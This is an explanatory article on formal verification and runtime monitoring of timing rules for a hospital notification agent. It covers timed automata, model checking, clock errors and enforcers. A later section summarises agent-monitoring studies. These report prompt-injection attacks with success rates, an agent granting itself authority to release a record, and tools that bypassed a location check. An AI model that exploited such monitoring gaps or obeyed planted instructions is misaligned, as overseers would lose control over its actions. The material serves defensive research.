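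Once a clock passes the largest number that any condition compares it with, its exact value no longer matters, so the number of regions is finite. For clock r, the largest number is the 45 in rule 4, which gives 46 whole values, 45 gaps between them, and one range for everything above, or 92 ranges in total. The same count gives 52 ranges for n and 22 for s. Together they have 105,248 combinations, before counting the different orders in which the clocks reach their next whole number. If the hospital measured time in seconds, there would be almost 20 billion. The automaton can't reach all of them, but Bouyer, Gastin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Zone-based verification of timed automata* that the number of regions still grows too fast for practical use.

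Practical tools use zones instead. A zone is a set of clock readings described by limits on the clocks and on the differences between them, so a single zone can cover a huge number of regions. For the hospital, the search proceeds like this:

- In Waiting, the notification arrived between minutes 0 and 10, so r is between 0 and 10 minutes ahead of n.
- The agent escalates when n is between 20 and 25, so r is then between 20 and 35.
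- In Escalated, r is therefore between 20 and 35 minutes ahead of s, and s is at most 10.

So r can't exceed 35 + 10 = 45. A model checker does this arithmetic with a table that stores the largest allowed difference between each pair of clocks, and between each clock and zero. Adding the limits along a chain of clocks can produce a tighter limit. Bouyer and colleagues give an example in which one clock is at most 4 ahead of a second, and the second is at most 5, so the first is at most 9. The work for one step grows roughly with the cube of the number of clocks. Measuring in seconds instead of minutes doesn't change the number of zones here.

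The search can produce new zones forever, for example if an agent sends reminders in a loop and one clock restarts at each reminder while another keeps growing. UPPAAL prevents this by replacing each zone with a larger one from a finite list. The larger zone may contain clock readings that no real run reaches, but UPPAAL still correctly determines which locations are reachable if the automata's conditions don't compare two clocks with each other. TChecker, a newer open-source tool, leaves the zones unchanged and drops a new zone if everything that could happen from it could also happen from an earlier one.

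### A time budget without slack

An engineer can now check whether the agent and the clinicians always keep rule 4. In UPPAAL, E<> tests whether any run reaches a certain situation, and A[] tests whether a condition holds in every reachable situation. The lecture slides *Intro to UPPAAL* give a general pattern for deadlines, which for the hospital becomes A[] (Escalated imply r <= 45). This formula is true if r never exceeds 45 while the senior's acknowledgement is outstanding.

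The answer is yes. In the slowest run, the notification takes 10 minutes, the escalation comes 25 minutes later, and the senior needs another 10. The total is exactly 45 minutes, so there is no slack. If the senior took 11 minutes, the hospital would break rule 4 even though the agent had met all its own deadlines. The check would also fail if rule 4 said "in less than 45 minutes", because exactly 45 minutes would then be too late.

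With a limit of 40 minutes, some runs would break the rule. A model checker could show one in which the notification arrives at minute 10, the agent escalates at minute 35, and minute 40 passes while the senior is still within the ten minutes allowed.

The budget also shows where the hospital could save time. The 20-minute wait and the senior's 10 minutes take up 30 minutes whatever the agent does. The agent controls at most 15 minutes: 10 before the notification and 5 between the earliest and latest escalation. To meet a 40-minute limit, the hospital could require the notification within 5 minutes, but that would again leave no slack. If the agent also had to escalate within 22 minutes of the notification, the slowest run would take 5 + 22 + 10 = 37 minutes, leaving three minutes of slack. A limit below 30 minutes would require a shorter wait or a faster senior.

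### A second notification that stops the clock

So far the automaton allows only one notification per result. Suppose the agent may send the clinician a second one, and rule 3 counts from the latest notification, as its formula G(escalate → ¬P<20 notify) requires. If the agent sends notifications at minutes 0 and 19 and nobody answers, rule 2 requires an escalation between minutes 20 and 25, but rule 3 forbids one until minute 39.

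The automaton needs one more clock, m, to measure the time since the latest notification, and the guard on the escalation becomes n ≥ 20 and m ≥ 20. At minute 25, n is 25 and m is 6. The automaton cannot continue, because the invariant of Waiting prevents any more time from passing, the guard blocks the escalation, and it is too late for the clinician's acknowledgement.

Bowman, Gomez and Su (2004), in *How to stop time stopping (preliminary version)*, call such a situation a timelock and describe how the author of one component can accidentally cause one and stop the entire system. Time in the hospital doesn't stop, so the agent would have to break one of the two rules. UPPAAL can find this conflict with the query `A[] not deadlock`, which checks whether some step is always possible, either immediately or after waiting.

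An engineer should run that query before trusting the answer to any other. Bowman and Gomez warn in *How to stop time stopping* (2006) that checks of most properties are correct only if the automaton has no timelocks. For example, if the engineer checks only rule 4 on the hospital's automaton, UPPAAL finds no breach, because in every run with a badly timed second notification, time stops before minute 45.

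The deadlock query can also miss a timelock. If the agent may send any number of notifications without a pause, the automaton can keep sending them at minute 25. There is no deadlock, because it can always take another step, but time cannot advance past minute 25. Bowman and Gomez call this a zeno-timelock, after Zeno's paradoxes about infinitely many steps in a finite time. One way to exclude it is to give every loop in the automaton a minimum duration, for example by requiring a minute between notifications.

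For a fixed sequence of events, simple arithmetic is enough to find the conflict. Let a and b be the times of the two notifications and e the time of the escalation:

- Rule 2: e − a ≤ 25
- Rule 3: b − e ≤ −20
- The timing of the second notification: a − b ≤ −19

The left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to −14, so the three conditions together would require 0 ≤ −14. The 14 minutes are the gap between minute 25 and minute 39. The same sum shows that a second notification at any time after minute 5 and before minute 20 causes the conflict. Conditions of this form make up a simple temporal network. *A Logic for Specifying Metric Temporal Constraints for Golog Programs* (Hofmann and Lakemeyer, 2018) proposes using such networks to schedule a robot's actions. Checking one takes much less computation than running a model checker, but someone first has to choose the sequence to examine.

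There are several possible repairs. If the deadline in rule 2 also restarted with each notification, an agent that sent one every 19 minutes would never have to escalate. If rule 3 simply took priority, the escalation would come too late for rule 4: with the first notification at minute 10 after the result, the agent couldn't call the senior until minute 49. A better repair is to count both rules from the first notification for each result, and to record any later message as a reminder that starts no clock:

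- Rule 2: G(first_notify → (F≤20 ack ∨ F20–25 escalate))
- Rule 3: G(escalate → ¬P<20 first_notify)

The automaton then no longer needs clock m, and the timelock disappears. With this repair, the hospital must accept that if the responsible clinician's shift ends and the second message goes to a colleague, the colleague may have only a minute or two to respond before the agent calls the senior.

### From formulas to automata

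The automaton in the table is a direct translation of the rules, done by hand. Translating by hand is feasible for four short rules but error-prone for a long list. Software can do the translation instead, because every MITL formula has a timed automaton that accepts exactly the infinite traces that satisfy the formula. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) uses this result for monitoring.

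To search for a breach, the engineer negates the rule, translates the negation into an automaton, and runs it in parallel with the agent's automaton. Any trace that both accept is a breach. The negation comes before the translation because a formula can always be negated, whereas Alur and Dill proved that some timed automata have no counterpart that accepts exactly the traces they reject.

The automaton for the negation of rule 1 starts a clock when a result arrives. It stops monitoring if a notification follows within ten minutes, and otherwise moves to a location called BAD. The agent satisfies the rule if BAD is unreachable.

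Windows that start later are harder to handle because several can be open at once. If each notification requires an escalation 20 to 25 minutes later, a simple translation would need another clock for every notification. The 2026 method of Srivathsan and Vishwanath limits the number of clocks by guessing when each required event will occur and merging the entries that one event can serve. They call these entries "obligations", which is only a bookkeeping term here. In a search for breaches of rule 1, for example, an "obligation" can require ten minutes without a notification, the opposite of the agent's duty to the hospital.

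Suppose the first notification comes at minute 0. Its escalation must then fall between minutes 20 and 25, and the search has guessed a time for it. What happens at a second notification depends on the guesses.

| Second notification | Guessed time of escalation | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 3 | Minute 24 for the first | Minute 24 is also 21 minutes after the second notification, so it doesn't store a new entry |
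| Minute 3 | Minute 21 for the first, 24 for the second | Minute 21 is too early for the second, but 24 suits both, so it changes the old guess to 24 and keeps one entry |
| Minute 19 | Minute 24 for the first, 40 for the second | No single moment suits both, so it keeps two entries |

For a window from l to u, the method needs at most 2 + 2⌈l/(u − l)⌉ entries at a time, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The limit is 10 entries for the window from 20 to 25 minutes, 2 for a simple ten-minute deadline, and 42 for a window from 20 to 21 minutes. Narrower windows may need more entries, and for a single instant the formula gives no limit. This explains why the method always finishes for MITL, which forbids exact times.

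Since the list of entries has a maximum length, the method can group the entries' ages and guessed times into regions and search a finite graph. It builds this graph directly from the formula, without first producing a timed automaton, and doesn't have its own software yet. Two tools published in 2026, MightyPPL and TEMPORA, do translate formulas into automata, and both accept operators that refer to the past, such as the one in rule 3.

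### A response time without a proven maximum

Engineers can often work out the longest time a piece of control software can take by analysing its code and the processor it runs on, but they have no comparable method for a language model that runs on an outside provider's computers. The length of the model's reasoning isn't fixed in advance, other customers share the computers, and a request may fail and have to be repeated. Most responses may take seconds while a few take many minutes, a pattern known as a long tail. Fable's ten minutes of reasoning in one *AgentTime* run would have used up all the time rule 1 allows.

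The invariant r ≤ 10 in the hospital's automaton is therefore unproven. Without it, the automaton could stay in Notifying forever, and a model checker would correctly report that the agent can break rule 1, but that result doesn't help anyone design the agent.

The easiest solution is to assume a maximum response time. The engineer measures the response times, adds a margin, and uses the total as an invariant. The result holds only if the assumption does, and measurements alone can't prove a maximum. If 1,000 independent requests all finished in time, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of requests are late. For a hospital with 50 critical results a day, 0.3% would still mean about one late notification a week. The estimate is also valid only if the provider's service stays as fast as it was during the test.

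A cut-off removes the need to know the language model's maximum response time. Suppose the software waits for the model's message until minute 8 and, if none has arrived, sends a standard message as a fallback action. If the messaging system delivers within two minutes, the notification arrives by minute 10 no matter how slow the model is. In the automaton, Notifying splits into two locations, Drafting with the invariant r ≤ 8 and Sending with a limit of two minutes. The proof now depends on a timer and a messaging system, whose time limits are easier to justify than the model's. The drawback is that some clinicians receive a less informative message. An earlier cut-off would leave more time for delivery but replace more of the model's messages.

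Probabilistic models estimate how often a breach happens instead of whether it can happen. In a probabilistic timed automaton, steps have probabilities, and a tool calculates the chance of a breach. In statistical model checking, a program simulates many runs and counts the breaches. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, about 18,400 runs are enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Getting within a tenth of a percentage point takes a hundred times as many. Simulating more runs is easy, but it can't correct inaccurate response times in the model. Treating requests as independent is especially risky because an overloaded service slows them all down together. A late rate of 0.3% could mean one late notification a week or dozens in one afternoon.

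For the hospital, a cut-off is the best basis for rule 1, because a late notification could harm a patient and a standard message is an acceptable substitute. A probabilistic model can help choose the cut-off by estimating how often clinicians would get the standard message. An assumed maximum alone is reasonable for a task such as an evening summary, where an occasional delay does little harm.

### Planning and learning with time limits

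Model checking tests an existing design, whereas synthesis computes when the agent should act so that it keeps the rules whatever happens outside its control. Hofmann and Lakemeyer (2021), in *Controller Synthesis for Golog Programs over Finite Domains with Metric Temporal Constraints*, do this for robots. A robot may have to calibrate its arm before using it, even though the program for its task doesn't include that step. Their method represents the program and the robot's hardware as timed automata and computes a controller that inserts the missing actions at suitable times. They proved that the controller satisfies all the timing constraints and that the program still has its original effects.

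The proof requires a finite set of objects, a fully known starting situation and runs that end. Those conditions suit a robot in a workshop better than a hospital agent, which may not know who is available when a result arrives. A developer could still use synthesis for a small part of the agent's work, such as the timing of notifications and escalations for one result.

An agent can also learn the timing by trial and error. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning*, trained a simulated robot on a 10-by-10 grid. It had to visit one cell between steps 10 and 15 and another between steps 25 and 30. It moved in the intended direction only 80% of the time and observed its true position 90% of the time. An automaton built from the MITL formula tracked the time windows. The robot received a reward of 100 for making both visits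 on time, and a visit too early or too late ended the attempt with no reward.

The trained robot succeeded in about 90% of attempts, which is good given the random movements but would be far too low for critical laboratory results. The automaton also had only one clock for the whole task, which Wang and colleagues name as a limitation. The hospital's rules need more than one clock, because the time limits in rules 2 and 3 start only when the notification arrives, and the agent doesn't know in advance when that will be.

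## Detecting a missed deadline while the agent runs

A model checker can show that the hospital's rules are consistent, but only by assuming, for example, that the on-call senior always responds within ten minutes. A monitor checks the actual run. To detect a missed deadline, it must establish that the required event has not occurred by that time, so it depends on its clock as much as on the agent's log.

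### How a monitor tracks a deadline

To check a rule of the form "act within d", the monitor keeps a list of open obligations and updates it in three situations:

- When a trigger arrives, the monitor adds an entry with the rule, the case number and the deadline, which is the trigger's timestamp plus d.
- When a discharge arrives, the monitor looks up the entry with the same case number. If the discharge's timestamp is no later than the deadline, it removes the entry.
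- When time advances, the monitor compares the current time with the earliest deadline on the list. If that deadline has passed, it reports a breach and marks the entry as late.

Suppose the laboratory releases result A at 14:00 and result B at 14:03. The list then contains A with the deadline 14:10 and B with the deadline 14:13. A notification about A at 14:06 removes the entry for A. If nothing else happens, the monitor reports a breach for B just after 14:13. The entry for B stays on the list, because the hospital's duty to notify continues after the deadline.

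If the monitor sorts the list by deadline, it only has to look at the first entry, so a hundred open results take hardly more work than one. The hospital's four rules need slightly different entries:

| Rule | What the monitor stores | What reveals a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The deadline for each result without a notification | The clock passes minute 10 after the result |
| 2 | The time of the first notification, and whether an acknowledgement came within 20 minutes | The clock passes minute 25 after the notification |
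| 3 | The time of the first notification | An escalation arrives less than 20 minutes after it |
| 4 | The deadline for each result without an acknowledgement | The clock passes minute 45 after the result |

Without case numbers, the amount of memory a monitor needs depends on the time interval. If every alarm needs an inspection within ten minutes, one inspection covers all the open alarms, so the monitor only has to store the oldest. If the inspection must come, say, 20 to 25 minutes after the alarm, the monitor has to store the alarms separately. Amara and colleagues point out that no fixed amount of memory is then enough in general, unless something limits how many events can occur in a given time.

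### Why agent events are not enough

A monitor that runs only when an event arrives can report a missed deadline late. Suppose result B is due at 14:13, the agent crashes at 14:04 before producing it, and the next event comes at 15:30. The monitor reports the breach at 15:30, 77 minutes after the deadline.

Grosen and colleagues give the monitor two inputs, the trace so far and the current time. The monitor returns "satisfied", "violated" or "inconclusive". One of their examples requires an event *a* within the first 10 time units and forbids an event *b* during the first 20. Suppose *a* occurs at time 3 and another event, *c*, at time 7. The verdict at time 7 is "inconclusive", because *b* could still occur. At time 22 the verdict is "satisfied", although no further event has arrived. A missed deadline likewise changes the verdict to "violated" without a new event.

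The monitor can learn the current time from regular clock ticks or from a timer. Ticks are simple, but a breach may go unnoticed until the next one. A timer set for the earliest open deadline avoids that delay. Grosen and colleagues also study how to calculate the minimum time before a definite verdict is possible, so the monitor can wait that long before checking. They proved that a program can always calculate this time for deterministic timed automata, in which each event allows at most one next step, but not for nondeterministic ones.

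Timers usually disappear when a computer restarts, so the monitor should save its list of open obligations to disk. After a restart, it can set the timers again and report any deadline that passed while it was down. Another program should check that the monitor is still running, because an absence of alerts could mean either that no deadline was missed or that the monitor has crashed.

### Which requirements a monitor can check

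A monitor can detect a violation of "respond within 5" once the deadline passes, but it can never detect a violation of "eventually respond", because a response may still come. Whether a monitor can detect violations is less obvious for longer formulas. A formula is violation monitorable if some monitor detects every violation after a finite part of the trace and never reports a false one. In November 2026, Amara and colleagues published a test for this property in MTL formulas that requires only reading the formula.

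An "always" may continue without end, but every "eventually" or "until" that the agent has to fulfil needs an upper time limit. To check this exactly, an engineer rewrites every operator in terms of "until", which turns each "always" into a negated "until", and then checks that every "until" without an upper limit is under an odd number of negations. Requirements about the next event are exempt, and the depth of nesting doesn't matter.

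| Requirement | Formula | Can a monitor catch every breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | G(result → F≤10 notify) | Yes |
| Rule 2 | G(notify → (F≤20 ack ∨ F20–25 escalate)) | Yes |
| Rule 3, future form | G(notify → ¬F<20 escalate) | Yes |
| Rule 4 | G(result → F≤45 ack) | Yes |
| Rule 4 without a time limit | G(result → F ack) | No |
| A notification within 10 minutes that someone eventually acknowledges | G(result → F≤10 (notify ∧ F ack)) | No |

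The test covers only future-time operators, so the table uses the future form of rule 3. The past form is no harder to monitor, because the monitor has already received all earlier notifications when an escalation arrives.

The formula in the last row contains a deadline, but a monitor still can't catch every breach of it. If the notification arrives on time and nobody acknowledges it, the acknowledgement could always come later. Amara and colleagues give a formula of the same shape and point out that it counts as monitorable under the weaker definition Grosen and colleagues use, which requires only that a definite verdict always remains possible. Anyone who relies on a monitor to find missed deadlines needs the stricter definition, which requires the monitor to catch every breach.

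A monitor can never report that rule 1 is permanently satisfied, because a later result might go unreported. But for each result, it can determine by minute 10 whether the rule was met. The monitor should therefore close each case separately, which also lets the hospital count them.

A formula that fails the test may still be useful. The mortgage rule G(month_starts → (¬month_ends) U payment) fails because its "until" has no upper time limit, but it works in practice because every month ends. If the software stopped recording the ends of months, a missed payment would never show up as a breach.

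### Wall clocks, monotonic clocks and late events

A computer's wall clock shows the date and time, and it can jump when software corrects it. If it jumps forward two minutes during a task with a ten-minute deadline, a program that subtracts wall-clock times will report a missed deadline after only eight minutes. A monotonic clock never goes backward and doesn't jump, so it is better for measuring elapsed time on one machine. Its readings usually start when the computer starts, so they can't be compared with readings from another machine or from before a restart.

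Sleep causes a different error, because the standard monotonic clock on Linux stops while the computer is asleep. If a laptop sleeps for 30 minutes after a critical result, a ten-minute timer based on that clock could expire 40 minutes after the result. A monitor can instead measure elapsed time with Linux's CLOCK_BOOTTIME, which includes time asleep, and keep UTC timestamps in the log for comparisons between machines. Whichever clock it uses, the monitor can't detect a missed deadline while its own computer is asleep, so it should run on a machine that stays awake.

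Log entries can also reach the monitor late or in the wrong order. If a phone receives the notification at 14:09:50 but the log entry takes 30 seconds to arrive, the monitor will find no delivery at 14:10 and report a breach. It should be able to withdraw that breach when the entry arrives. If the notification's entry arrives before the result's, the monitor has no open obligation to close. When the result's entry arrives, the monitor may then open an obligation that never closes. It can prevent this by keeping unmatched notifications for a while, or by waiting briefly and sorting events by timestamp.

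Sorting works only if the timestamps are comparable. *Distributed Runtime Verification of Metric Temporal Properties for Cross-Chain Protocols* (2022) assumes a known maximum difference between any two clocks, and treats the order of events on different machines as certain only if their timestamps differ by more than that. Suppose the clocks can differ by 30 seconds. If a clinician's phone records an acknowledgement at 14:26:10 and the agent's server records an escalation at 14:26:25, nobody can tell from the timestamps which came first, or whether the agent broke a rule against escalating after an acknowledgement. *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (2024) notes that this uncertainty affects recorded traces as well as live ones, so checking the log the next day doesn't help.

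### A 30-second error and a rule for the margin

Suppose the laboratory releases a result at 14:00:00 and its clock is correct. The notification reaches the clinician at 14:09:45, 15 seconds before the deadline. The messaging system's clock is 30 seconds fast, so it records the delivery at 14:10:15. The monitor calculates a delay of 10 minutes and 15 seconds and reports a breach that didn't happen. If that clock were 30 seconds slow, a delivery at 14:10:20 would appear as 14:09:50, and the monitor would miss a real breach.

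Let d be the deadline, m the measured time between trigger and discharge, and ε the largest possible difference between the two clocks. The true time lies between m − ε and m + ε, which gives three cases:

- If m ≤ d − ε, the action was on time.
- If m > d + ε, the action was late.
- Otherwise, the timestamps can't settle the question.

If the deadline is ten minutes and the measurement can be off by up to 30 seconds, a measured time of 9:30 or less is certainly on time and one over 10:30 is certainly late. The false breach, at 10:15, is between the two, so the monitor should report it as uncertain. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022) generalises this idea by replacing each timestamp with an interval from the earliest to the latest possible time.

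To be certain of meeting the deadline, an agent should aim for 9:30 by the recorded times. For a minimum delay, the margin is added instead, so an escalation should come at least 20 minutes and 30 seconds after the notification. The window in rule 2 shrinks at both ends, to between 20:30 and 24:30. If a window is shorter than twice the possible error, no moment in it is certain to satisfy the rule.

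Thirty seconds is a large error for computers that synchronise their clocks. According to *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019), methods such as the Network Time Protocol (NTP) make timestamps accurate enough to check deadlines of seconds or milliseconds. The hospital should therefore measure how far its clocks differ and treat a 30-second difference as a fault to repair.

If both timestamps come from the same clock, any constant error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A constant transmission delay also cancels if it is the same for both events. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) separates this constant delay from jitter, the part that varies from one event to the next, so that only the jitter needs a margin.

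Before reporting that an event is missing, a monitor must also allow for the time its log entry might take to arrive. *Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties* (Henry, Jéron and colleagues, 2024) studies systems whose parts each have their own clock and monitor. Its algorithm calculates when a monitor can safely give a verdict and updates that time as new information arrives. If a result is released at 14:00, clocks differ by up to 30 seconds and log entries take up to a minute to arrive, the monitor can safely report a missed notification at 14:11:30.

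The patient shouldn't have to wait for that certainty. The monitor has no record of a delivery at 14:10, so it can raise an alarm then and wait until 14:11:30 to add the breach to the hospital's statistics.

### Measuring slack

A yes-or-no monitor gives the same verdict for a notification sent after one minute and one sent after nine minutes and 59 seconds. Quantitative monitoring, which signal temporal logic allows, instead returns the margin by which a run meets or misses a requirement. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes an open-source library of the same name that calculates this margin for robots and other machines. In one example, a signal must never exceed 1.1. The result is +0.048 for a run that peaks just below the limit and −0.198 for a run that exceeds it by 0.198.

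RTAMT measures distance in the value of a signal, not in time. If the hospital represents the notification as a signal that changes from 0 to 1, the result for rule 1 is the same whether the change comes at minute 1 or minute 9.

Another problem is the delay before a verdict. RTAMT handles a formula about the future by rewriting it as one about the past. For example, "a request must lead to a grant within five time units" becomes "if there was a request five units ago, there has been a grant since then". The second formula needs no future data, but the library can't use it to check a request until five units after the request. For rule 1, the verdict would come at minute 10, too late for a warning.

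Both problems disappear if the software supplies the elapsed time as a signal. Let e be the number of minutes since the oldest result that still lacks a notification. Rule 1 then requires that e never exceeds 10, and RTAMT can return 10 − e at any moment. Slack also subtracts the time the agent still needs. With the two minutes already assumed for delivery, the slack is 8 − e:

| Minutes since the result | Time left | Slack | Possible response |
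|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6 | None |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | Warn the agent that time is short |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | Send the standard message |
| 9 | 1 | −1 | Alert the laboratory staff, as the notification may be late |

The warning at minute 5 comes three minutes before the cut-off for the standard message, so the agent can still act on it. If the clocks can differ by 30 seconds, the hospital should subtract that from the slack as well.

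Tracking slack over longer periods also reveals gradual slowdowns. If notifications took three minutes last month and take eight minutes now, a yes-or-no monitor reports no change, even though a slightly slower model could soon cause breaches. RTAMT can return the lowest slack so far, so the hospital can see how close it has come to missing a deadline.

A good score can also mean that the monitor had nothing to check. On a day without critical results, the agent satisfies rule 1 without doing anything. Yamaguchi and colleagues address this with an extension that separates a system's inputs from its outputs. If no request arrives, the score for the system's response is infinite, so engineers can distinguish an idle system from one that responded well.

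Predictions might give even earlier warnings. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) proposes that a language model could learn from earlier traces which events are likely to come next, so that a monitor can estimate the chance of a breach. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments, and Ferrando acknowledges that querying a language model may take too long for systems with strict time limits. For a ten-minute deadline, subtracting the elapsed time from the limit is easier and more reliable.

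### Monitoring evacuation and supply agents

The October 2026 medical evacuation study by Kekatos and colleagues shows how a monitor works with an agent's tool calls. It also covers an agent that plans military supply convoys and one that handles personal data. For all three agents, trusted software between the model and its tools records events in the same format, with a timestamp, the actor, the kind of event, the tool, its arguments, and labels for the content. Because the agent doesn't write these records, it can't misreport its own calls.

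One tool call can make several facts true at once. It might create a casualty's record, assign it a location and mark it as confidential. Kekatos and colleagues therefore group all the facts from one call into a single entry, or time point, in the trace. If a monitor measured time in steps and treated each fact as a separate step, this call would appear to take three steps. The monitor would then apply time limits incorrectly without producing an error message.

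Splitting a call can also break a formula that uses real timestamps. The hospital's formula for rule 1 requires "notify" and "responsible" to be true at the same entry. If the software writes the notification and the current duty roster as separate entries, a correct notification doesn't satisfy the formula.

Kekatos and colleagues checked their monitor by running the same rules in MonPoly, which reads a timestamped log and lists the variable values that break an MFOTL formula. MonPoly requires formulas for which that list is always finite, so they split the launch rule into three parts. The 18 evacuation runs gave 32 time points, and the two monitors reported breaches at exactly the same six.

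That agreement provides little evidence about deadlines, because only one of the six breaches depended on elapsed time. In that breach, the agent launched for an urgent casualty whose record was more than an hour old. The researchers also ran the rules without their time limits in DejaVu, another existing monitor, and it found the other five breaches. Two parts of the launch rule were never breached, because every run included the required clearances. The comparison also exposed an error in how the researchers' software placed events in the exported log.

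Monitoring took an average of 5.2 microseconds per event on a desktop-class processor, and 99% of events took less than about 13 microseconds. These figures exclude the language model and the network, which are far slower, so the time added by the monitor should rarely matter.

The main experiment used nine attacks and nine harmless runs for each of the two military agents. Each attack is a series of calls that leads to a forbidden result, such as a casualty's record reaching an organisation that is not allowed to have it. The full system checks time and order, location, and the text in messages and records, and it can refuse a call before it takes effect.

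| Active checks | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless runs with a refused call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Time and order only | 78% | 0% |
| Each call on its own, with no memory of earlier calls | 67% | 33% |
| All three, refusing only certain violations | 11% | 0% |
| All three, also refusing suspected violations | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the same for both agents, but the supply attacks are deliberate copies of the evacuation attacks, so they don't double the evidence. A larger test with 400 randomly varied scenarios per agent also had no missed attacks or false refusals. The random variation revealed an error in an earlier version that refused all 33 legitimate requests of one kind.

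Two other faults matter for any monitor that waits for a discharge. Kekatos and colleagues found that the agent could issue its own authority to release a record, which satisfied the rule meant to restrain it. They fixed this by checking who caused each event. In the hospital, the agent must likewise not be able to create a clinician's acknowledgement. Kekatos and colleagues also found three tools that could place a record somewhere forbidden without going through the location check. A hospital monitor would have a similar gap if the agent could page the senior through a tool that doesn't write to the log.

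These results come from a simulation, which limits what they show. The researchers designed the attacks against their own rules, and the random scenarios come from the same seven families of attack. The scenarios did not vary clock errors or late log entries, which are likely in a real hospital. In a small test with a real language model, the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, planted instructions led to a forbidden result in 6 of 12 runs without the system and in none of 12 with it. That confirms the software works with calls from a model, but there were too few runs to predict how often it would fail.

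### Combining different monitors

Kekatos and colleagues divide every policy into the same three kinds of check. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, lets the developer choose the monitors. His software, AgenticRV, sends each monitor only the parts of an event it needs and converts the results to a shared set of values: permit, reject, inconclusive or error. A developer can then replace one monitor without changing the agent.

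His main experiment concerns an agent that repairs computer systems and reports on the incident. An existing monitor called Reelay checks that the agent has recent approval and a recent backup before a repair. A short program checks where the report goes and whether it contains a secret key. Six of the 34 tool calls were unsafe. Each monitor alone let two through, but together they blocked all six and none of the 28 safe calls. This shows that the monitors complement each other, but because the calls followed a fixed script, it doesn't measure how often a real agent would need them.

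In this experiment, Reelay measures time in steps, and a step passes only when the agent attempts or completes a tool call. Approval remains valid for six steps. If the agent does nothing for three hours, none of that time counts toward the limit. Removing events that seem irrelevant also lowers the step count, which makes old approvals look newer. Ferrando notes that a real-time limit would need a monitor that uses timestamps, such as MonPoly.

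Each case also needs its own identifier. In a further test, Ferrando removed the incident numbers from the events, and an approval for incident A then allowed the agent to send a report about incident B. With the numbers restored, the monitor blocked that report.

Ferrando tested the timing more thoroughly than Kekatos and colleagues did. He compared Reelay with a separate program on every sequence of up to four events, and the two programs agreed on all 5,910 verdicts. He then tried 35 combinations around the time limits, including approvals exactly six and seven steps old. The hospital should test its own limits the same way, with notifications just before, at and just after minute 10.

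AgenticRV processes events in the order they arrive, and Ferrando leaves clock differences between machines out of its model. If events go missing, the software marks the affected monitor as out of sync instead of continuing with old information. Adding AgenticRV with one monitor increased the time for a simple agent run from about 0.2 to 1.3 milliseconds. The test monitor returned its answer immediately, so most of the increase comes from the surrounding software and isn't comparable with the 5.2 microseconds reported by Kekatos and colleagues.

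It makes sense for the hospital to combine two monitors, one to check the four timing rules and another to check that each message names the right patient, test and value. But in both studies' experiments, the monitors check rules only when the agent makes a call, so the results don't show that a monitor would notice an agent that has stopped making calls.

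## Making the required action happen in time

If the hospital's monitor raises an alarm at minute 10, the deadline has passed and the clinician still doesn't know about the result. To meet rule 1, if the agent hasn't sent the notification, software has to send it early enough to arrive before the deadline.

### Blocking, delaying and causing

An enforcer may be able to block an action, hold it and release it later, or cause an action that the agent never proposed. Which of these powers it needs depends on how the agent could break the requirement.

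| Form of requirement | How an agent breaks it | What the enforcer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Respond by a deadline | It does nothing | Cause the response |
| Wait a minimum time | It acts too early | Block or delay the action |
| Act inside a window | It acts too early or not at all | Block or delay the action before the window opens, cause it before the window closes |
| Do not use something that has expired | It uses the expired item | Block the use |
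| Repeat at intervals | It skips a repetition | Cause the next repetition |

After a block, the agent has to decide whether to try again. Suppose the hospital agent tries to call the senior 18 minutes after the notification. Blocking the call upholds rule 3, but the agent breaks rule 2 seven minutes later if it hasn't called again. Xiao and colleagues saw an agent fail to retry when they tested ContrAgent, their tool that blocks calls that violate a procedure and tells the agent why. On healthcare tasks, the agent completed 83% of the permitted tasks with the tool and 90% without it, because it could have retried after a block but didn't.

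A delaying enforcer would hold the call until minute 20. Before releasing it, the enforcer has to check that the call still makes sense, because the clinician may have acknowledged at minute 19.

Causing an action demands the most. The enforcer needs permission to act, something to send, and a rule for when to start.

### How WhyEnf meets a deadline

WhyEnf, the enforcement tool of Hublet and colleagues, can cause actions as well as block them. The developer first sorts all events into those the enforcer can cause, those it can suppress (block), and those it can only observe. In the hospital, the enforcer could cause a standard message and suppress an escalation that the agent proposes. It could only observe the laboratory's result and the clinician's acknowledgement.

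The enforcer gets a chance to act at three moments:

- Before an action that it can suppress, it may block the action or add others.
- After an action that it can only observe, it may add a corrective action.
- Just before each tick of the clock, it may cause an action even if nothing has happened.

The last of these makes deadlines enforceable. Suppose a company must delete a user's data within 30 days of a request, and a request arrives on day 10. The enforcer stores the obligation with the number of days remaining, which falls from 30 on day 10 to 0 on day 40. If the company still hasn't deleted the data by then, the enforcer causes the deletion just before the clock moves to day 41. If the company deletes the data earlier, say on day 25, the obligation disappears and the enforcer never intervenes.

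Hublet and colleagues judge an enforcer by whether it is sound, meaning that every run it produces follows the rule, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change runs that already follow the rule. An enforcer that deleted the data as soon as a request came in would be sound but not transparent, because it would override a company that was going to delete the data on day 25. An enforcer that waits until the last moment gives the company its full 30 days.

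Before running, WhyEnf checks whether it has enough control to enforce the formula. It would reject rule 4, G(result → F≤45 ack), because it can observe both events but control neither. The check also suggests which events the developer could put under the enforcer's control. For rule 4, the enforcer would need the power to suppress results or cause acknowledgements. The hospital must refuse both, since the enforcer could then satisfy the rule by hiding a result or faking a clinician's reply.

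To test WhyEnf's speed, Hublet and colleagues replayed a real system's log, with 5,630 events over 515 days, against seven data protection rules. WhyEnf could enforce six of them. The seventh requires a company to eventually use all the data it collects, and WhyEnf could block a use but not cause one. When they replayed each day of the log in about 0.2 seconds, the slowest decision took 96 milliseconds. They didn't connect a live system, so this figure covers only WhyEnf's share of the delay.

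### Rewriting the hospital's rules for an enforcer

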